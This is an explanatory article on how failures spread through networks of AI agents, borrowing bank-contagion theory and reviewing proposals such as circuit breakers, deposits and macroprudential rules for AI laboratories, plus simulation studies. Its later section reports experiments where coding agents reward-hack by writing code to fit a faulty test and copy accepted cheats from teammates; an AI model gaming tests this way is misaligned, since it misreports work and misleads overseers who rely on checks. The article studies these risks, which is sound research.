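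The argument from irreversible harm is the most convincing of these. Courts and insurers already put rough prices on leaked data, so the harms do not entirely lack a common unit. Agents that hold money could also have something like a buffer. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent pay a deposit before it takes on high-stakes tasks. The deposit would go to an insurance pool or to the victim if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. This would compensate the victim and give the agent's owner a reason to be careful. But a bank's buffer also stops the loss from spreading further, whereas a deposit cannot recall an error that other agents have already copied.

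### Failing together without infection

A hundred agents might each fail on 1 percent of tasks. If they fail independently, one agent fails per task on average, and more than five fail together on only about one task in 1,900. If they all run on one model with one flaw, the average is still one failure per task, but all hundred agents fail together on one task in 100 and none fail on the others. An operator who tracks only the average failure rate cannot tell these cases apart. In the second case, the agents fail together because they share a common exposure, like Haldane's banks that all managed risk with the same models, rather than because one agent infected another.

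Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding agents does not dilute this kind of risk. In their model, each agent's harm is the sum of a part of its own, with average μ, and a shared shock of size M that strikes with probability p. They then look at the average harm per agent in the worst cases, say the worst 5 percent. As the number of agents grows, this settles at

M p / 0.05 + μ

provided that p is at most 5 percent. With M = 1, p = 3 percent and μ = 0.15, the shock accounts for three fifths of the worst cases, so average harm in those cases is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 per agent. The ordinary average is only 0.18. Without the shared shock, harm in the worst cases would shrink towards 0.15 as agents were added, because their separate mistakes would cancel out.

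Running agents on different models, the obvious remedy, may not be enough. A further theorem shows that if agents copy each other's behaviour more when conditions are bad, their harm rises and falls together even though they share no model and suffer no common shock. In the illustration, each agent passes on 10 percent of the average behaviour of its peers in normal times and 60 percent under stress. Average harm is 0.17 overall and 0.29 in the worst 5 percent of cases. The theorem depends on agents copying each other more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture.

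Nagaraj and Lee chose all of these numbers to show how the theorems work and did not estimate any from real agents. Estimating them would be hard even with good records, because an operator may have seen the whole population fail only once, or never. The cause also can't be determined from the number of failures alone, since a hidden flaw in a shared model, infection from agent to agent, and mutual imitation can all produce the same surge.

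### A threshold for infection

Nagaraj and Lee model infection itself with a standard result about epidemics on random networks. If an agent has c links on average and a fault crosses each link with probability q, the threshold is at cq = 1. An outbreak stays small below this threshold, however many agents there are. Above it, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a fraction S of all agents, where S = 1 − e^(−cqS). In the example with 8 recipients, cq is 1.6 and S is 64 percent.

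Dividing the agents into isolated groups limits the damage from a single starting point. At cq = 2, an outbreak reaches 80 percent of the agents if they are undivided, 20 percent if they are split into four groups, and 5 percent if they are split into sixteen. This protection is lost if an attacker can start outbreaks in every group at once.

Agents that talk to each other can also spread harm by persuasion, a route that banks do not have. A compromised agent can exploit a shared password or tool, but it can also ask another agent to do something and make the request look authorised. Nagaraj and Lee add the two routes together. If the technical route has a value of 0.8, it is safe by itself. If persuasion contributes another 0.4, the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31 percent of the agents. A security team that has isolated passwords and tools may therefore underestimate the risk if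 it measures only the technical route. Adding the values is correct only if an agent persuaded to take a harmful action can then spread it by both routes. Otherwise the larger value determines whether an outbreak grows, and in this example it would stay small.

The random network is a further simplification because it has no real hubs. Nagaraj and Lee expect other networks to have a threshold too, but not necessarily at 1 if it is calculated from the average number of links. Hubs would generally lower the threshold, because an outbreak that reaches a hub can spread along many new links.

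*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses the same ideas more loosely. It lists "network effects" as one of seven factors that can make groups of agents fail. Because software is easy to copy and acts quickly, the report expects networks of agents to be larger, faster and more densely linked than the human networks they replace. It warns of phase transitions, for instance if a developer's update accidentally connects or disconnects a vast number of agents. It also describes foundation models, which developers adapt for many uses, as critical nodes, because every agent built on one inherits its flaws. Overlapping training data could give even rival models some of the same weaknesses.

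The chapter on network effects contains no model of contagion, so it cannot be used to estimate how many links are too many or how far a failure would spread. It also treats a shared model as a node in the network, which blurs a practical difference. Cutting the links between agents can contain an infection, but it does nothing about a flaw that every agent already has. However, Hammond and colleagues point out that messages can degrade as agents pass them on, which neither the bank models nor the epidemic model includes. In their own small test, news articles lost more of their factual accuracy as AI repeatedly rewrote them.

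### Remedies borrowed from finance

Hammond and colleagues suggest using more varied models, releasing updates gradually, watching for agents that behave alike, and securing the systems that most others depend on. These proposals resemble Haldane's advice to map the financial network and protect its super-spreaders. Other researchers borrow specific rules from exchanges and bank supervisors.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind worry that very capable AI may first appear as a network of agents with complementary skills, not as a single system. They propose keeping such agents in controlled markets with circuit breakers, which are automatic rules that slow or halt activity when it looks dangerous. The triggers could include a surge in transactions between agents, one group taking too many resources, or a sudden rise in the rate at which agents create new tools. A mild response would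 raise charges or slow particular agents, and the most severe would pause all non-essential activity until someone found the problem. The researchers also suggest a small tax on each interaction, modelled on financial transaction taxes, and barriers between parts of the market. For example, an agent that runs code would have to go through a monitored gateway to reach one that holds data.

The five-second halt in the Flash Crash gives this idea some support, since prices steadied afterwards. But a halt in a share market gives buyers time to return, and pausing agents has no comparable effect. Agents that have copied an error will still have it when they restart, unless someone has found and removed it. The scheme from Tomašev and colleagues does require an investigation before activity resumes. They designed it for future networks and call for prototypes, starting with narrow, controllable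 uses.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) focuses on the laboratories that build the models rather than on agents. Most AI safety rules are microprudential, meaning that they test one model or company at a time. Mehta wants macroprudential rules, which aim at the safety of the whole system, and adapts six mechanisms from Basel III (the international bank rules agreed after the 2008 crisis) and its accompanying supervision.

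| For banks | Mehta's version for AI laboratories |
|---|---|
| More capital for riskier assets | More testing, auditing and isolation for riskier models |
| Stricter rules for systemically important banks | A tier of "Systemically Important AI Institutions" |
| Capital requirements that rise in a credit boom | Controls that tighten when AI capabilities advance quickly |
| Standard public disclosures | Published figures on computing power, safety tests and incidents |
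| "Living wills" for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model |
| Technical experts at the central bank | A government unit with its own machine-learning experts |

A laboratory would enter the top tier if its failure would endanger others because of its capabilities, its concentration of computing power or the number of products that depend on it. The scheme covers models that laboratories use internally, often before any release. A central coordinator would look for problems shared by several laboratories, such as the same trick for getting past a model's safeguards working at two of them within one reporting period. The links Mehta lists include shared model designs, training data, cloud providers and software tools. Almost all are common exposures, so the scheme relies more on the theory of similar banks than on the theory of unpaid debts.

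Mehta claims to borrow the function of each bank rule rather than its form. This is doubtful for capital requirements. Capital absorbs losses after they happen, whereas extra testing makes them less likely, so Mehta's "safety buffers" serve a different function despite the similar name. Mehta acknowledges other gaps. A laboratory has no balance sheet of capabilities for an auditor to check, and no market continually reprices the risk it poses. AI capabilities can change within weeks, leaving supervisors little time for judgement. If the safeguards fail, there is no equivalent of a central bank that can stop a panic by lending. Mehta also concedes that ratios and tiers might give false assurance without the conditions that make them work in banking.

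### Whether stopping agents can be enough

Nagaraj and Lee challenge any plan that relies on watching agents and stopping them in time. If irreversible disasters arrive at a rate Λ, the probability of at least one within a period T is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

and no amount of monitoring while the agents run can change it. At a rate of one every 20 years, the chance of a disaster within ten years is 39 percent, whether there is one monitor or a thousand. Only measures taken beforehand can lower the rate, such as a cap on orders that a trading agent has no means to exceed. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, reach a related conclusion from law. They argue that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective once firms can no longer foresee or control what their AI does.

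Nagaraj and Lee's formula depends on the strong assumption that the irreversible action takes no time and that monitoring cannot affect how often it occurs. The conclusion follows almost directly from this assumption. They acknowledge that a halt can work if an action takes some time to become irreversible and the monitors detect the problem and react within that time. In their example of a reversible fault, a trading agent drifts towards its borrowing limit and would reach it in 20 seconds. Monitors that check ten times a second catch the problem after about 3.5 seconds, while monitors that check every 30 seconds may not check until after the agent has reached the limit.

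Part of the disagreement is over which measures count as prevention. A compulsory waiting period before a large payment becomes final gives monitors time to stop it, but Nagaraj and Lee class the waiting period as prevention because someone has to build it in beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues would use halts but also restrict each agent to the permissions its role requires.

The formula also gives only the chance of at least one disaster, and a circuit breaker may still limit how many follow. If a faulty update leads a hundred agents to delete their databases one after another, halting them after the first deletion cannot restore that database, but it may save the other 99.

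## Experiments on how failure spreads among AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have tested parts of this theory by putting AI agents into simulated banks, funds, markets and programming teams. Many of the agents run on language models, AI systems that read written instructions (a prompt) and reply in text.

### Runs on a single bank, borrower or fund

A bank can fail without owing anything to another bank. If many depositors withdraw early, the bank has to sell assets at a loss to pay them, which leaves less for those who stay. Depositors who expect many others to withdraw therefore have a reason to withdraw too.

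Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, had language models play bank depositors. Fifteen agents hold a total of 15 units in one bank, and in each of twelve rounds an agent can leave its money in or withdraw it at face value. Money that stays to the end earns 11.4 percent. The bank has 1.125 units in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets, which gain 13.1 percent by the end but fetch only 85 percent of their face value if the bank sells them early. On these figures, the bank can pay out about 8.5 of the 15 units early and still cover what it owes the remaining depositors. In a second game, eight lenders decide, as their loans fall due, whether to demand repayment or extend the loan (roll it over).

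Fu and colleagues ran each game five times with each of seven models, using the same model for every agent in a run. The bank failed in 77 percent of runs and the borrower in 83 percent, although both would have survived if every agent had stayed. The researchers then let agents make promises to stay, which the simulation enforced.

| Agreement | Bank failures (of 35) | Borrower failures (of 35) |
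|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 29 |
| The bank or borrower pays for promises | 16 | 17 |
| The bank or borrower asks for promises without paying | 10 | 13 |
| Depositors or lenders form their own coalition | 9 | 15 |

Coalitions cut bank failures to 26 percent. That is only one run fewer than with unpaid promises, which did better in the lending game. Some of the improvement is automatic, since a depositor bound by a promise cannot join a run. But coalitions also seem to have reassured the agents outside them, who put their chance of withdrawing at around 20 percent. Without any agreements, that figure rose towards 53 percent.

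The failure rates don't show how often real banks would fail, because Fu and colleagues chose settings in which failure was possible but avoidable. In the lending game, if both of the first two lenders demand repayment, the borrower ends up insolvent by only about 0.02 units. Of the 29 failures without agreements, 26 happened before any of the borrower's assets had matured.

Each depositor reports a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation draws the decision at random. An agent that reports 7 percent in every round has a 58 percent chance of withdrawing at some point in the twelve rounds. If all fifteen do this, they withdraw about 8.7 units on average, which is enough to make the bank fail. So a run can happen even when every agent is very likely to stay in any given round.

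Results also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Without agreements, the bank survived and the borrower failed in all five runs with DeepSeek's model, while the bank failed in every run with four other models. Each run used only one model, so the experiment can't show whether a mix of models would be safer.

Language models looked steadier in a working paper from the European Central Bank. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, let 30 of a fund's 50 investors decide, once, whether to take out their share. An investor who leaves gets 1. If W investors leave, each one who stays gets

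2θ (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the economy. The 1.25 reflects a fire sale, since the fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to pay out 1. When θ is below 0.5, leaving is always better, and above about 0.77, staying is. In between, the better choice depends on the others. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else leaves and 0.79 if the other 29 all do, so theory allows either outcome.

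Anand and colleagues filled the 30 places either with copies of the language model DeepSeek R1 or with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of the reward from each choice and, after each trial, moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest result. It experiments often at first and later almost always makes the choice with the higher estimate.

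The researchers then added a risk of default, so that staying paid more than before with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff was unchanged, so in theory nobody should have acted differently. The language models hardly changed their behavior, but the Q-learning programs now left in large numbers even where staying was clearly better. At θ = 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average if everyone stays. But five defaults in a row, which have a 1 in 3,125 chance, lower a program's estimate of that payoff from 1.6 to below 1, the guaranteed payoff from leaving. Such a streak is likely at some point in half a million trials, and a program that has stopped staying rarely corrects its estimate.

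The language models stayed closer to theory because their prompt contained the payoff formula, so they could work out the average payoff. They also made only one decision, so earlier bad luck could not affect it. The Q-learning programs had to infer everything from results. The two groups of agents therefore had different information, as well as different ways of reasoning.

In the middle range, some language-model investors left and others stayed, although all had the same prompt. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, attributes this split to the theory, which allows two outcomes in that range and gives no reason to expect one over the other. When each investor received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, the theory predicted a single outcome, and the language models' choices closely matched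 that prediction.

These results are compatible with the bank runs that Fu and colleagues saw, because their bank is in the range where theory allows a run and their agents see how much money has already left before they decide again. But neither experiment includes a second institution to which failure could spread. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), an interview about *Ex Machina*, Kazinnik names connected funds as a possible next step.

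### Runs that cross from one bank to another

In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) simulated three banks with 50 depositors each. They modelled two on Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, which both failed in 2023, and the third on a regional bank that survived. Depositors see their bank's finances, the last round's withdrawals and posts from their neighbours in a social network, which they tuned with Twitter data from the crisis. The banks owe each other nothing, but panic can spread between them through shared depositors and a general spillover of bad news.

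First Republic failed in 20 percent of runs with only the shared depositors switched on, and in 5 percent with only the social network. It failed in 65 percent with both, and in 85 percent when the news spillover was added. This resembles Nagaraj and Lee's example of two weak routes that together cross the threshold. The figures are rough because each comes from 20 runs.

Rajan and Ruaño also conclude that more links among a bank's own depositors make runs more likely and faster, but they give no single-bank figures for this. The nearest evidence is that First Republic's failure rate rose from 80 to 100 percent when the number of links went from zero to twice the usual number, with the other two routes at their normal strength. In another comparison, where the researchers varied the news spillover and the shared depositors rather than the number of links alone, First Republic collapsed within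 five or six rounds of Silicon Valley Bank's failure.

The language models contribute little to these findings. The prompt tells depositors that they are more likely to withdraw if many neighbours are worried, so some of the contagion comes from the models following the prompt. Depositors that follow a fixed formula instead of using a language model reach the same tipping point. Silicon Valley Bank's decline was also scripted, and the main table of language-model results comes from a single run.

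### Harmful agents in one market

In *WolfSociety*, between 100 and 2,000 agents exchange messages and trade in one market for 30 simulated days. Each agent has eight links on average. A minority run a pump-and-dump scheme, in which they buy a thinly traded asset, talk up its price and sell to the agents they have persuaded. *WolfSociety* counts a run as a collapse if, on any day, harmful messages have spread widely and either the price is badly distorted or trading is drying up.

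A society of 100 agents has a 50 percent chance of collapse once 4.7 percent of them are harmful. In a society of 2,000, 2.2 percent is enough. The number of harmful agents needed still rises from about 5 to 44, or by roughly 70 percent each time the society doubles in size, so a fixed number of them does less damage in a larger society.

In the two sizes of society where the researchers tried it, doubling the average number of links let messages reach more agents and lowered the critical share by 1.7 percentage points, about half its usual value. Making agents follow messages more closely had no clear effect.

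The collapse depends little on the market and spreads mainly through messages between agents, so it works more like an epidemic than a fire sale. When the researchers hid the market's reactions from the agents, the critical share hardly changed. When they stopped harmful messages from travelling beyond the first recipients, the probability of collapse stayed below 50% at every share they tried.

The finding also probably has little to do with AI. Only 5 to 10 agents in each society use a language model, and they only adjust a few settings every five days. The rest follow fixed rules. In a smaller comparison, the critical share fell from 5.0 percent in societies of 100 to 3.0 percent in societies of 1,000 with the language models, and from 4.75 to 3.0 percent without them. With six runs per condition, neither fall is statistically clear. A standard model of cascades, with no AI and no market,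 gives an even steeper fall, from 1.5 percent at 100 members to 0.2 percent at 2,000. *WolfSociety* mostly measures how messages spread through its simulated network.

The critical share also depends on the type of fraud. It was between 10 and 15 percent when harmful agents placed fake orders instead. When they traded with each other to fake demand, even a 12 percent share caused no collapse.

### A cheat that teammates copy

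The clearest evidence that failure spreads among language models comes from outside finance. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave about 20,000 agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty. Correct code failed this test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which meant writing code to fit the test despite instructions not to.

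When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, they could read a record showing their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. One example was usually enough to make an agent cheat, which supports the earlier argument that agents pass on errors in full.

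Catching cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record also cheated. Vaid mainly argues that agents treat acceptance as permission, because they copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted. But even a rejected cheat shows agents how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better when the system had not yet approved the cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82 percent when it was marked as accepted.

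Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. On the first problem, when the honest agents said nothing, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent within three rounds. When they posted warnings, the share was 12 percent after three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

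Whether cheating spreads also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Agents like this could help stop cheating from spreading in a network of different models, but Vaid's networks did not test this, since all their agents ran on one OpenAI model. Operators also can't assume that every model from one developer will resist. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

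Restarting agents may contain an outbreak of cheating, provided that the new agents do not inherit the old record. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, the rate of cheating on a new problem in the same conversation was 70 percent, compared with 32 percent among agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 percent.

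### Large shocks and dense networks

According to the 2015 threshold result, dense networks protect banks from small losses but spread large ones. Testing for the same reversal among agents requires varying the size of the shock and the density of links together. Vaid kept both fixed in the large networks, with one planted cheater and six neighbours per agent. *WolfSociety* varied the share of harmful agents at two densities and found that more links made collapse easier, as an epidemic model predicts. It reports no range in which the denser society was safer.

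*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing for a reversal. In its experiment, 1,000 language-model agents each decide whether to share messages their neighbours have shared. The fraction of agents who start the cascade ranges from 2 to 26 percent, and the random networks average two or five links per agent. The cascade's final reach grows smoothly with the starting fraction when agents average two links, but jumps at a threshold when they average five. This jump resembles the phase transition in bank networks, but a reversal would also require the denser network to spread small shocks less than the sparser one. There is little reason to expect that, because here too each neighbour receives the whole message rather than a portion of it.

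Links might still be useful if agents check each other's work. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) derives a lower limit on links, below which majority votes are too unreliable, and an upper limit, above which errors spread. The upper limit assumes that each extra link brings extra messages. If each agent can send only a fixed number of messages, adding links no longer makes an outbreak easier to start, at least in the paper's simplest case. The paper's experiment found that more exposure spreads more errors, but did not find a best density between the two limits.

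All of these agents worked in simulations or test environments. None of the studies tested for contagion among deployed agents, so they don't show whether it has already happened. Vaid's teams were the closest to real use, since they ran on publicly released models and wrote code. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and did not establish how often one arises in deployed teams.
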